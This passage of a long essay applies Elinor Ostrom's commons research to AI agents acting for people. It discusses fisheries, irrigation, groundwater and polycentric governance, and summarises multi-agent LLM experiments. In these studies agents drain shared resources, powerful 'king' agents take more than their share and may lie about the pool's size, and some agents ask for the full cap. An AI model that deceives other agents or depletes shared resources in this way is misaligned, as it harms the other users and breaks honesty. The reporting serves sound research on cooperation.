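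Ostrom reports that Lam compared 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some governed by farmers and others by the national government. The farmers often built with mud, trees and stones, while foreign donors had paid for better engineering on government canals. Yet after Lam allowed for differences such as size and terrain, the farmers' systems were in better condition, delivered more water and produced more food. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sanctions, because these farmers also met, talked and wrote their own rules.

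Starting with small fines protects honest people from a monitor's mistakes. Suppose a guard wrongly accuses an honest farmer in 2 per cent of seasons and catches a habitual thief in 40 per cent. If the fine is always 15, the honest farmer can expect to pay 3 over ten seasons and the thief 60. If the fine is 1 the first time, 5 the second and 25 each time after that, the honest farmer can expect to pay only about 0.3, and the thief still 57.

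A small fine also shows the farmer who pays it that the guard is watching, and shows the neighbours that they are not the only ones obeying the rules.

Escalating penalties only work if the guard knows who has offended before. A thief who could return under a new name each season would pay the first-offence fine every time, for a total of 4 instead of 57. Banned reporters at curl did much the same when they opened new accounts. Websites that can link an agent to its principal could use graduated penalties, first slowing the agent down, then charging for access, and blocking it only after repeated abuse. Without that link, they have to be either lenient or harsh with every visitor.

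Cheap courts keep small disputes from escalating. If a hearing costs 50, nobody will bring a dispute over water worth 10. The farmer who lost the water may instead take it back at night, which the other farmer will see as theft. A court as cheap and quick as Valencia's makes even a minor complaint worth bringing. The players in Ostrom's laboratory games had no court. In the games without communication, a player who thought a fine was unfair could not ask why it had been imposed or appeal it, but could pay to fine someone else.

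Disputes between AI agents might be small, numerous and over in seconds, so even a court that meets every Thursday would be slow. Software could settle many of them by checking records, such as how many requests an agent sent. It would be harder to automate decisions about whether a report was careless or an honest mistake, the sort of question that curl's maintainers and Wikipedia's editors spend their time on.

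### What groups of AI agents do

Simple programs behaved much like people in the token game. Ostrom describes a 1997 study in which Deadman gave artificial agents rules of thumb similar to those that human players seemed to use. The agents' returns rose and fell as the human players' returns did. They ended up near the self-interested equilibrium with 10 tokens and near zero surplus with 25.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model shared a resource, such as a lake where the fish doubled each month up to a limit. The researchers tested 15 models, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The successes depended on the agents being able to talk to each other. Agents also did better when they had to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These models are now old, and several newer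 experiments have used different rules as well as different models.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could not communicate at all. Four copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, drew electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds. Each had to keep its own power supply going. The instructions warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to preserve the reserve.

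All three models preserved the reserve when it could replace the 11 kilowatt-hours the group needed each round. When it could replace at most 9.2, the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. To close the gap, each agent had to cut its draw by less than half a kilowatt-hour a round, out of a nightly demand of 10. A planner acting for the whole group could have sustained the reserve, and so could purely self-interested users who gave enough weight to later rounds. The agents' mistake was therefore closer to short-sightedness than to selfishness. More reasoning effort helped Gemini a great deal but made no significant difference to the other two.

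This result corresponds to the first row in Ostrom's table, where people who could not talk also did badly, so it doesn't show that the models are worse than people. The agents also could not see what the others had taken.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave agents far more power over their situation by letting them write laws as short computer programs. A checker tested each proposal, the agents voted, and the laws that passed took effect automatically. Five agents shared a GovSim lake for 12 rounds, and the group succeeded if it lasted all 12 and no agent starved. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, five times each.

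When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of groups with laws succeeded, compared with 52.5 per cent without. This seems to support self-government, although the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made. Laws did not help when food ran short. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually yield only 28 units of fish a round, enough for four of the five agents, who each needed 7. No group without laws succeeded, and only one of 40 with laws did.

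The agents understood the arithmetic and often proposed removing a member. Across the three versions, about 370 of their 2,171 proposals would have removed an agent named in the checker's preview. Only 1.6 per cent of those passed, compared with 35 per cent of proposals to limit catches. When Rehm put one removal law to the agents in different forms, they approved it 8 per cent of the time if the preview named the victim and 55 per cent if the removal would happen in the future. A note that removal required due process reduced their approval more than a note that the victim would die.

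This is not evidence against sanctions, because the agents facing removal had not necessarily cheated, and many people would want voters to refuse to starve an innocent colleague. Expulsion is also the last step in a system of graduated penalties, but this game often required it early. Groups did better when they had an alternative to expulsion. With a shared treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units per round for 14 rounds, 11 of 40 groups succeeded, ten of them without losing anyone.

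In many commons, users do not have equal votes. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted an experiment with human players from Cox, Ostrom and Walker's *Bosses and Kings*. Four copies of a model shared a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds, and whatever they left doubled each round, up to the original 120. Every 3 dollars an agent took earned it 1 dollar, while every 3 dollars left in the pool earned each of the four agents 75 cents. Taking 3 dollars therefore earned an agent 25 cents more in that round than leaving them, and cost the other three a total of 2.25 dollars.

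In the unequal versions, one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "boss" could take up to 30 dollars, the same limit as everyone else. A "king" could take everything that was left, and in the final version could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
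|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

Across all 11 models that Borah tested, groups collapsed sooner when the powerful agent took a larger share. GPT-5's groups survived every run under a boss with a 30-dollar limit, but lasted fewer than four rounds on average under a king with no limit. Limiting the largest user seems to have helped these groups more than the good behaviour of the other three agents. But each model was run only five times per condition, and GPT-4o's groups survived under kings with no limit.

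Limits also have side effects. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and the system reduced any request above 30 to 30. Abdullah X used four small or older models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and counted how many agents that needed less than 30 still asked for exactly 30.

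Self-interested agents asked for exactly 30, the limit, in none of 256 cases when it was hidden and in 7 when they could see it. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 to 16. When agents were also told to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what the task needed, both counts fell to zero. Showing the limit had a small effect, since 240 of the 256 welfare-maximising agents that saw it did not ask for exactly 30, but a website could easily publish such an instruction beside its limits.

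Trying to serve the common good caused a larger problem for GPT-4.1 Mini. With no limit in place, the group used capacity with an efficiency of 0.997 when each agent looked after itself. Efficiency fell to 0.825 when each agent tried to maximise total welfare, because some asked for enough to cover the needs of the whole system. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis, so it is a lead for further work. It suggests that agents told to serve the common good also need to be told how to share.

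None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and in the three longer games, copies of the same model played together. On the open web, an agent interacts with unfamiliar agents built by other companies and cannot see their instructions.

### When agents speak for people

The agents in these games had no real person's money at stake, and the people in Ostrom's laboratory spoke for themselves. With delegation, one party gains and another does the talking. Some of what made talk and fines work among people may carry over to delegated agents, but some probably will not.

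Delegation could make promises more reliable, because people who choose a program in advance and cannot change it, as in the collective-risk games, have in effect bound themselves. Most principals, however, can rewrite an agent's instructions at any time, and even a small change in wording can matter. In Rehm's experiment, one added sentence raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Someone who cannot check an agent's instructions or hold its principal to the result therefore has little reason to rely on the agent's promise. Ostrom's players kept their word mostly because they had given it face to face. It is an open question whether people feel bound by a promise that their agent made and that they may never have read.

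Cooperation also depends on whether people know they are dealing with a machine. In 2019 Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner who was either a person or a bot. Bots that people took for human drew more cooperation than real people did. This advantage disappeared when players knew their partner was a bot, and they did not become more cooperative over time, although the bots kept cooperating. Disclosing that a partner is a machine may therefore reduce cooperation. Hiding it is a poor solution, because penalties could then miss the right person. In the mixed collective-risk groups that failed, people likewise misjudged who had contributed more.

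Anger can lead people to punish cheats at their own expense, and this is hard to replace when AI agents act for them. Suppose a player pays 10 to fine a cheat, whose better behaviour then saves each of the eight players 5. The group gains 30, but the player who paid loses 5. A furious player may pay anyway. An agent told to save its principal money will leave the fine to somebody else, and if all the agents do this, nobody punishes the cheat. However, an agent need not take revenge. Members of a group could agree that their agents will take turns fining anyone who exceeds an agreed share, by a set amount. This would preserve the punishment that anger motivates, provided each member could check that the others had not switched the fines off.

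Reputation may benefit most from automation. An agent could look up thousands of past dealings before deciding whether to trust a stranger, whereas a villager remembers only a few dozen neighbours. This works only if identities are hard to discard and competitors cannot fill the records with false complaints.

A penalty can deter only the principal. Castellón's fines of a few pennies mattered partly because a farmer had to pay them in front of people he knew. If a website charges an AI company a few pennies when its agents overuse the site, the company may treat the fine as a running cost, and the user who gave the order may never hear of it. A penalty would have more effect if it slowed that user's requests or came out of a deposit the user had paid.

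### AI that helps people agree

AI can also help people do their own bargaining. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues described a system that reads a small group's opinions on a divisive political question and drafts a statement that all its members might accept. The members criticise the draft and the system revises it. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

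People can agree on a statement more easily than on a limit, because a statement doesn't require anyone to give up income. A mediator may not be able to end overuse just by calculating the best plan, since players in Moir's experiment who received such a plan soon ignored it. A mediator would probably be more useful if it got members to make promises, reported their total use after each round, and gave them a chance to complain.

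Two experiments came closer to this by letting AI manage groups of people playing for money. In a 2023 study by McKee and colleagues, an AI system recommended which players should form or break connections. By the end, 77.7 per cent of choices were cooperative, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose connections stayed fixed. Earlier methods had isolated people who didn't cooperate, but this system steered them into small groups of cooperative players. In a 2025 study, Koster and colleagues trained a system to divide a shared resource among players who could return some of what they received or keep it all. It learned to temporarily give less to players who kept everything. The researchers then wrote a simpler version whose rules players could understand, and players liked it better.

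Neither system had been exposed to Ostrom's work, yet both arrived at something like graduated sanctions, with mild pressure and a way to regain good standing. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from short games in which researchers owned the system and wanted the group to do well. A mediator owned by one of the parties would be more like Borah's king, who sees what everyone else has taken and can lie about how much is left.

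## When technology changes faster than the rules

The shared resource in Ostrom's laboratory games worked the same way in every round, so a good agreement kept working. But farmers and fishers may settle on a sensible limit that a new kind of boat or a new buyer then makes useless.

In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom (2005) accepted that a commons can fail even when it has the features on her list of design principles. She named five threats to small, self-governed ones:

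1. Rapid change from outside, for example in technology, population or the supply of labour and materials.
2. Failure to teach the next generation the reasons behind the rules.
3. Uniform schemes copied from elsewhere, along with easy money from outside.
4. Corruption and other opportunism.
5. A lack of larger institutions to provide reliable information, settle disputes cheaply and help after disasters.

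Ostrom drew her list of threats from fieldwork, theory and other scholars' findings, and did not measure how often each one causes harm. Some are undramatic. A community's founders may seek wide agreement before an expensive project because they know a bare majority is a poor basis for it, while successors who know only the written rule may push through projects that nearly half the members oppose. Outside money is another threat. The World Bank raised its spending on "community driven" projects from $325 million in 1996 to over $2 billion in 2003, yet one evaluation found new schools with few books in them. "Analyzing institutional failures and fragilities", a chapter of *Governing the Commons*, gives a more hopeful example from a large Sri Lankan irrigation system, where an experimental project organised farmers from the ground up, without a fixed plan, and overcame their reluctance to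 work on the canals.

Rapid change matters most for AI. Ostrom thought users could adjust to slow change, and perhaps to moderate change, if they could see its effects. Adjusting gets harder as change speeds up and as more things change at once. Rapid change endangers groups that rely on voluntary compliance more than organisations that can force people to contribute.

### Why the rule comes late

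New equipment increases what its owner can take from the first day. A rule takes longer, because users have to notice the damage, agree on its cause, choose a limit and find somebody to enforce it. They also need a reason to start. In the calculation that Ostrom set out in 2000, a user supports new rules only if

D > C1 + C2 + C3

D is what the user expects to gain by replacing the old rules. C1 is the effort of devising and agreeing on new ones, C2 is the short-term cost of changing how one works, and C3 is the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep. The rules change only if D is greater than C1 + C2 + C3 for enough users to carry the decision.

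Suppose the three costs add up to 12 for each fisher. Better rules would be worth 2 to each fisher this year, and that gain doubles every year as boats become more powerful and do more damage. Nobody has reason to act until the fourth year, when the gain reaches 16. If the fishers then take two years to agree and appoint guards, the boats will have become four times as powerful. If their power doubled only every ten years, it would grow by just 15 per cent in those two years.

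In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, Ostrom (2009) points out that where a government does not recognise a group's right to organise, anyone who loses a vote can ask officials to overturn the result. Such groups have therefore relied almost entirely on unanimity, which makes every change slow.

How long users can afford to take depends on how much more pressure the resource can bear. If it can withstand H times the present pressure, and pressure doubles every T months, they have

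time available = T × log₂(H)

A resource that can bear eight times the present pressure will reach its limit after three doublings. That takes three years if pressure doubles annually and thirty years if it doubles every decade. Real growth is rarely so regular, but the calculation shows why a procedure that served a village well for centuries can suddenly be too slow.

### Maine's sea urchin rush

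Japanese diners prize sea urchin roe, and in 1987 buyers supplying them reached Maine, in the north-eastern United States. The state had recorded no urchin landings in the previous two years. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues describe what followed in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*.

| Period | Landings (million pounds) | Value ($ million) | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
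| 1987 | 1.4 | 0.24 | None |
| 1993 | About 42 | – | Minimum size and summer closure, a year after the first permits |
| 1996 | 25.8 | 29 | Joint management and limits on fishing days, two years after a freeze on licences |
| 2000–04, yearly average | 8.2 | 11 | Fewer fishing days over time |
| 2005–09, yearly average | 2.8 | 4.2 | |
| 2009 | 1.45 | 1.8 | |

The urchin catch grew thirtyfold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. At a steady rate it would have been 17 times its 1987 level by 1992, when the state first required a special permit. The state froze licences in 1994, after the catch had peaked and nearly 3,000 divers and draggers were already licensed. By 2009 only 411 people were still fishing for urchins.

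For the first few years there was little sign of harm. Urchins were so crowded that they had eaten most of the kelp and were starving, and thinning them out improved the roe of the rest. Rising prices then hid the decline. Fishers received about 17 cents a pound in 1987 and $1.24 in 2009, and their total income peaked in 1995, two years after the catch did. By Ostrom's calculation, D stayed small until late in the boom.

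Johnson and colleagues blame the collapse mainly on scale. Well-fed urchins gather near the tops of underwater ledges, where the kelp grows. When divers take them, hungry urchins move up from deeper water, and after a month or two their roe is good enough to sell. A diver who takes only the best and then waits can harvest the same ledge again. But if divers strip the ledge, kelp takes over, crabs shelter in it and eat the young urchins, and the ledge can stay without urchins for a long time.

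These processes happen over tens of metres, or a couple of hundred at most. The state divided its coast into two zones, each at least 100 miles long, and a council of about 15 people from the industry and two independent scientists advised it. Maine had limited entry to the fishery, but any diver licensed for a zone could work any ledge in it. Each ledge was therefore still open access, and if a diver left urchins to grow, someone else was likely to take them. One fisherman said that telling another diver about a good spot would be like "handing the guy my wallet".

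The explanation rests largely on interviews with four fishermen, a buyer and two government scientists, though it fits what biologists know about urchins. Atlantic Canada offers a partial test, because officials there gave individual fishers exclusive areas. Those fishers harvested selectively, but the results were mixed at best, and disease seems to have been one reason. A closer match of scale may therefore be necessary but not enough. We also cannot separate the effects of scale and timing in Maine, since the catch had already fallen by more than a third when the council began work.

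Lobster fishers on the same coast did much better. Their stocks fell sharply around 1930, for unknown reasons. Fishers and their associations lobbied for state laws that protect young lobsters and proven breeders and limit the number of traps. They also made their own rules reserving each harbour's waters for people who live nearby and fish from it, so that neighbours can watch one another. Ostrom (2008), in *The Challenge of Common-Pool Resources*, reported that stocks had risen above their nineteenth-century level. She partly credited favourable sea conditions, but cited simulations in which fishers who did not monitor each other overfished.

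Johnson and colleagues add that lobster management works at several scales, each roughly matching the biology and the groups fishers had already formed. Lobster fishers also had decades to work out their rules, while urchin divers had six years before their catch peaked.

### Buyers who move on

Japan's own urchin stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, and its importers turned to Korea, the Pacific coast of North America, Chile and Russia before the trade reached Maine in the north-western Atlantic. Within Maine, harvesting began near Portland, where the first buyers were, and moved east county by county as urchins ran out. This followed the worldwide pattern but happened much faster, partly because the buyers already had business contacts along the coast.

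In *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (2006), Berkes, Hughes and colleagues argued that fishing can exhaust stocks faster than regulators can respond. Ostrom describes the roving bandits of the title as large, powerful boats that strip one place of a valuable species and leave before the authorities react. In Maine's sea urchin fishery, however, local people did the diving and only the demand moved from place to place, so keeping foreign boats out would not have saved the urchins.

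A buyer who can go elsewhere loses little when a fish stock runs out, and an absentee herd owner who plans to sell soon loses little when a pasture is overgrazed. An AI company is in a similar position if its tools overwhelm the reviewers of one software project, because it can use the tools on another project the next day and leave the reviewers with the backlog. Berkes and colleagues concluded that fisheries need institutions with broad authority and a global perspective, which take even longer to build than local ones.

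### Boats, nets and pumps

In northern Norway, poor equipment protected the fish for centuries. Ostrom takes the case from a 1990 study by Ottar Brox. Large shoals came within reach of the coast for only a short season. The part-time fishers there had neither the boats to follow them nor the means to preserve a bigger catch, so destroying the stock was almost impossible.

A 1938 law let fishers negotiate enforceable prices, so they could keep more of the profit just as better boats and storage were making larger catches possible. After the Second World War, foreign fleets arrived with more capital and more powerful equipment. Like curl's maintainers before AI, the coastal communities had never needed to limit anyone and had no institutions that could do so.

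Slow growth does not guarantee a good outcome. On the Sri Lankan beach, the number of nets grew over decades and the law limited it early, in 1933, but nobody enforced the limit.

Water users around Los Angeles adapted slowly but in time. Cities, companies and other well owners were pumping groundwater faster than nature replaced it. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) describes court cases over three basins, in which the pumpers negotiated limits among themselves and asked judges to make them binding.

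| Basin | Lawsuit began | Final judgment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | 1937 | 1944 | 7 years |
| West | 1945 | 1961 | 16 years |
| Central | 1962 | 1965 | Under 4 years |

Sea water entered part of West Basin before its users reached an agreement, and they had to help pay for a barrier of injected fresh water. But the basins held enough water to last until the users settled. Central Basin settled fastest despite having the most users, because its pumpers could copy terms their neighbours had already tried and knew what a long lawsuit would cost. A community facing a new technology may therefore save more time by borrowing a tested rule than by speeding up its own meetings.

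### AI's doubling times

AI adoption has been fast compared with these cases, reaching more than a third of Norwegian workers within about three years of ChatGPT's release. But what matters for any one commons is how quickly the pressure on it is growing, and national adoption is a poor guide to that.

By May 2026, curl was receiving four to five times as many security reports as in 2024, so the number had doubled roughly every ten months, faster than Maine's urchin catch did. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow halved about every seven months between November 2022 and September 2026. Entry to the professions is changing more slowly. The shortfall in young Americans' employment in occupations exposed to AI grew by four percentage points in the year to June 2026.

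The next table shows how long some of the institutions in earlier sections took to act after ChatGPT's release. This overstates the delay for problems that appeared only later.

| Institution | Response | Date | Months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Banned AI-written answers | December 2022 | Under 1 |
| Gentoo | Banned contributions made with AI | April 2024 | 17 |
| curl | Asked reporters about AI and banned those who sent slop | May 2025 | 30 |
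| English Wikipedia | Made it easier to delete AI-written articles | August 2025 | 33 |
| arXiv's computer science section | Stopped taking unreviewed surveys and position papers | October 2025 | 35 |
| English Wikipedia | Banned AI-generated text in articles | March 2026 | 40 |

Stack Overflow acted fastest but still lost the most, because its rule addressed the wrong part of the problem. Its ban on AI-generated answers could stop bad answers but not bring back programmers who no longer asked questions.

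Curl's record is more encouraging. Between May 2025 and October 2026, the maintainers made major changes to their reporting arrangements about once every four months. If reports double every ten months, they increase by about a third in four months, so the rules were not falling hopelessly behind. But the team ran out of time to handle the reports, and better rules could only partly make up for that.

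Few institutions can change their rules as quickly as the curl project does. A profession that wanted every firm to train beginners would have to persuade its members, and perhaps a legislature, then wait years for the first new experts. Pressure on expertise may be growing more slowly than it is on curl, but the remedy is slower by a much larger factor.

### Faster rules

AI could shorten some of the steps by monitoring a resource continuously, searching for rules that similar communities have tried, and drafting a new rule in minutes. In Rehm's experiment, AI agents wrote laws as short programs that took effect as soon as they passed a vote.

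AI might help communities test rules before they adopt them. Ostrom compared rule-making to designing an aircraft such as the Boeing 777, which has 150,000 subsystems. Engineers cannot analyse every combination, so they build models and try them in simulators and wind tunnels. She once modelled ten farmers who wanted to build an irrigation system, and found two combinations of rules that would serve them best. But to compare just seven rules, she had to make twelve assumptions about the farmers and their land, and changing any major one could have reversed the result. AI could run thousands of such models overnight, but someone would still have to check whether the assumptions fit real farmers.

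Agreement is harder to speed up, because people who will lose income under a rule need time to judge whether it is fair and whether others will follow it. Ostrom advised groups with little trust to begin with small changes that most members would follow. A rule imposed quickly can even destroy one that took years to develop. In the Turtle Islands of the Philippines, villagers and outside conservationists had spent over a decade building a system that protected most sea turtle eggs while allowing some collection. In 2001 a national law banned all collection, but the government could not enforce it. By one preliminary estimate, the share of eggs conserved fell from about 80 to 40 per cent within roughly a year.

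A rule's effects are also slow to appear, even when people draft the rule quickly. Urchins usually begin to spawn at age three, so a rule that protects the young cannot show its full effect in one season.

AI may also increase the growth of pressure on a shared resource more than it speeds up the community's response. Suppose a community needs 24 months to change a rule: four to notice the problem, twelve to agree, two to write the rule, and six to see whether it works. If pressure doubles every 12 months, it will quadruple in that time. Now suppose AI eliminates the time needed to notice the problem and write the rule, but also cuts the doubling time to six months. The process then takes only 18 months, but pressure grows eightfold over that period.

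Rules that adjust themselves avoid part of this race. In 1986 New Zealand gave some of its fishers tradable quotas of a fixed size. The biological estimates behind the quotas needed correction, and in 1990 officials replaced each fixed amount with a share of a total that they set every year. They could then lower everyone's catch without renegotiating each person's share. Such quotas depend on honest counting. British Columbia puts observers on its trawlers to record every catch, whereas quota systems without effective monitoring have had considerable under-reporting.

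Curl's limit of two open code changes per person works more like New Zealand's first quotas, because the total still rises with the number of contributors. A weekly limit on the total, based on reviewers' available hours, would hold at any rate of growth. Such a limit would be riskier for security reports, because if 70 arrived in a week and the team had time for 20, someone would have to choose, without reading them, which 50 should wait.

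## Polycentric governance at global scale and machine speed

The curl project's maintainers can ration their own time, but they have no authority over the companies whose AI tools find the flaws. A legislature could regulate those companies, but its members would not know which reports are worth the maintainers' time. Commons researchers often respond to such mismatches by recommending polycentric governance, in which many decision centres are formally independent, overlap, and take account of one another.

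Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) developed the idea for American cities. Vincent's wife, Elinor Ostrom, later applied it to commons. A city region could contain dozens of towns, counties and special districts. Reformers called this "organized chaos" and wanted to merge these bodies into one government, sometimes nicknamed Gargantua. The three scholars saw no reason to assume that a single government would do better. Overlapping bodies may offer different services to different people, as the FBI and a town's police do.

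Having many independent bodies isn't enough, however. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, restated three conditions for such a system to work efficiently:

1. Each body covers roughly the area that its decisions affect.
2. Bodies cooperate on projects from which they all gain.
3. They have somewhere to settle their disputes.

He admitted that the 1961 article had neglected another requirement, which he took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. The centres need general rules within which they can adjust to one another. Without these conditions, a region has only fragmented authority. Polycentric governance also differs from ordinary decentralisation, in which a ministry can take back the powers it lends to its branch offices.

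### Nested layers under Los Angeles

Elinor Ostrom's eighth design principle, nested enterprises, applies the same thinking to a commons that is part of a larger system. In the groundwater basins around Los Angeles, for example, court settlements limited pumping, but limits within West Basin could not protect it on their own. Some of its water seeps in from Central Basin, so West Basin's users could cut back and still run short if Central Basin's users did not. Somebody also had to build and pay for a barrier against sea water. By the mid-1960s, several bodies shared the work.

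| Layer | Body | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| One basin | Association of water users | Share information and negotiate limits |
| Both basins | Replenishment district, created in 1959 | Charge everyone who pumps, and buy water to refill the basins |
| County | Flood control district | Run the barrier and the refilling works |
| Region | Metropolitan Water District | Import water from the Colorado River |
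| State | Courts and a state watermaster | Make the limits binding, and publish what each user pumps |

The associations knew who was pumping but could not tax anyone, and the county had the engineers. The replenishment district could tax users, so even those who had stayed out of the negotiations paid towards the barrier. Users had to persuade the state legislature and then the voters to create the district, because no existing body covered both basins and could charge the people who benefited.

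In the review by Cox and colleagues, nested layers had the weakest support of the eight principles. In Los Angeles, the layers helped because each did a job that the others could not. Counting communities with several layers doesn't capture that, which may explain the weak support.

### What overlapping centres do well and badly

The best comparative evidence on scale comes from policing. In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Neither group found a large central department that did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments also produced more from the same resources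 than the most efficient ones in areas with fewer.

Some police services worked better at a larger scale, as areas were more efficient when only a few bodies ran radio communications and crime laboratories. Later research on community policing, which also relies on close ties between residents and officers, found much less encouraging results when governments adopted it widely. One explanation is that federal money and incentives pulled local departments in another direction, so formally independent departments may have little independence in practice.

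A small town can get the benefits of scale without joining a large one. From 1954, new cities near Los Angeles could buy services from the county under the Lakewood Plan. The county priced one police car on continuous patrol, with its support services, and each city decided what to buy. A city could also produce services itself or, for some work such as street sweeping, hire a private firm. A volunteer software project could likewise have a large organisation's AI check incoming reports and still decide for itself what counts as a flaw. But the project would need an alternative supplier, particularly if the organisation that checks reports also sells the tools that write them.

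Studies of forests provide evidence on local knowledge. Researchers compared 76 legally protected government forests with 87 other forests and found no statistical difference in foresters' ratings of vegetation density. In a separate study of 178 groups of forest users, forests tended to be denser where the group did more monitoring. This is a correlation, and people may watch a good forest more closely because there is more to steal. Even so, these findings are a reason not to judge a system by its legal form.

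Independent centres can also try different rules and copy what works. Central Basin's users copied their neighbours' settlement, and several software projects copied curl's summer pause. When one centre fails, another can step in. Pasadena, a city near Los Angeles, suffered badly from smog but was too small to control it. Counties set up air pollution districts, and when these proved inadequate, the state of California took on a growing role.

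Having several agencies check the same products helps much less when they make the same mistakes. If three agencies each catch 80 per cent of dangerous products and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8 per cent get past all three. If all three rely on the same AI model to look for danger, they may miss mostly the same products, and the share that gets past all three could be close to 20 per cent.

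Pasadena's smog also illustrates the first drawback of polycentric governance, that problems fall into gaps between jurisdictions. Another drawback is free riding. A city that releases its sewage just below its own boundary saves money, and the people downstream can't vote there. *Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) describes the same problem on a larger scale, where global corporations can escape the consequences of the damage they do by moving to another jurisdiction or resource.

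Accountability also becomes harder to establish. Stern notes that responsibility for climate change looks very different depending on whether researchers attribute fossil fuel use to those who burn the fuel or to those who use the resulting goods. Similarly, the operator of an overloaded website could blame the company that runs the crawler or the customers who asked it for answers, and each choice would lead to a different rule.

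Coordination is slow when many bodies can veto a decision. If ten must agree and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten agree is 35 per cent. Legal scholars call a resource an "anti-commons" when too many people can block its use. *Governing the Commons for two decades* (Berge and van Laerhoven, 2011) describes an Icelandic case that shows why vetoes are not always bad. In the 1990s a new company sought the nation's health records to develop drugs, and the government awarded it rights to them. The doctors and scientists who held different parts of the records had enough control to block enforcement of those rights and bargain over access. The company was probably wrong to expect a profit, so the delay may have done little harm.

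### Scaling up the design principles

Elinor Ostrom thought that lessons from villages could inform international cooperation. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, which she wrote with Michael McGinnis, gives three reasons: many local and global problems are similar in substance, the underlying logic of the dilemma is the same, and a global regime that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. The logic may well be the same, since Hardin's calculation applies whether there are ten herders or ten billion, but people who face the same dilemma can have very different means of escaping it.

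Stern, a psychologist who studied energy use, set out those differences. The last column of the table extends his comparison to AI delegation.

| | Local commons | Global commons | AI delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A forest or a watershed | The planet | Often a local resource with users worldwide |
| Users | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions | Millions |
| Awareness | People take from it on purpose | Damage is a by-product | By-product: users want an answer and never see the server |
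| Who bears the damage | Mostly the users | Largely other people, some not yet born | Largely others, such as volunteers and future trainees |
| Culture and institutions | Shared | Mixed | Mixed |
| Learning from experience | Feasible | Limited | Quick for server load, slow for expertise |

The first row matters most for AI. Seven people handle curl's security, and they can meet, talk and trust one another like the villagers of Törbel, but anyone on earth can direct an agent at their project. Drawing boundaries still makes sense here, because a website or a project can decide whom it admits and on what terms, whereas Stern judged that it makes no sense for a global commons such as the climate.

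Rozas and colleagues, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, adapted Stern's comparison to large digital communities such as Wikipedia. They set aside two of the differences he identified, arguing that use does not degrade digital goods and that these communities have ways to learn. The first argument holds for the text of an article, but less well for the time of the volunteers who check it.

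Stern concluded that most of Ostrom's principles apply to global commons but are harder to carry out. He reworded some and added others. Berge and van Laerhoven give his final list, which he meant to cover new technologies as well as natural resources. He treated the dangers of such technologies as "common-pool hazards", risks that fall on people other than the technologies' users.

| Stern's amended principle | A version for AI delegation |
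|---|---|
| Invest in science on the resource, its users and the people affected | Measure professionals' unaided skill before and after they adopt AI |
| Set up independent monitoring that answers to everyone affected | Give outside researchers access to companies' data on what their agents do |
| Let the affected parties help frame the questions, interpret the science and write the rules | Include patients, trainees and volunteers, as well as companies and their customers |
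| Combine scientific analysis with broad deliberation | Have the parties test a shared measure together before they argue over limits |
| Have higher-level bodies help lower-level ones take part | Pay for reviewers' time, and supply small projects with tools and legal advice |
| Connect many kinds of institution, from local to global | Let a website's limit, a profession's training rule and a state's penalties support one another |
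| Plan for institutions to change | Put review dates in rules, and tie limits to measured capacity |

The list requires more of governments and large organisations than Ostrom's did. Her seventh principle only required them to let users organise themselves. Stern points out that households often misjudge which actions would cut their emissions most and lack the money to take them, so being allowed to organise helps them little. Unpaid maintainers are in much the same position. Stern also thought that local autonomy might need limits, because a company or town that is completely free to act can push its costs onto others. A country could do the same by welcoming AI firms whose agents overload websites abroad.

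Stern's evidence is thinner than Ostrom's. She derived her principles from dozens of commons that had lasted or failed, whereas he acknowledged that global resources offer few successes to learn from. He therefore extended her principles by reasoning, and several of the results would be hard to fail outright, since almost any ministry can claim that it invests in science and plans for change.

### One AI aggregator or many

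*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise argument for having many centres. It concerns AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and then influence those beliefs.

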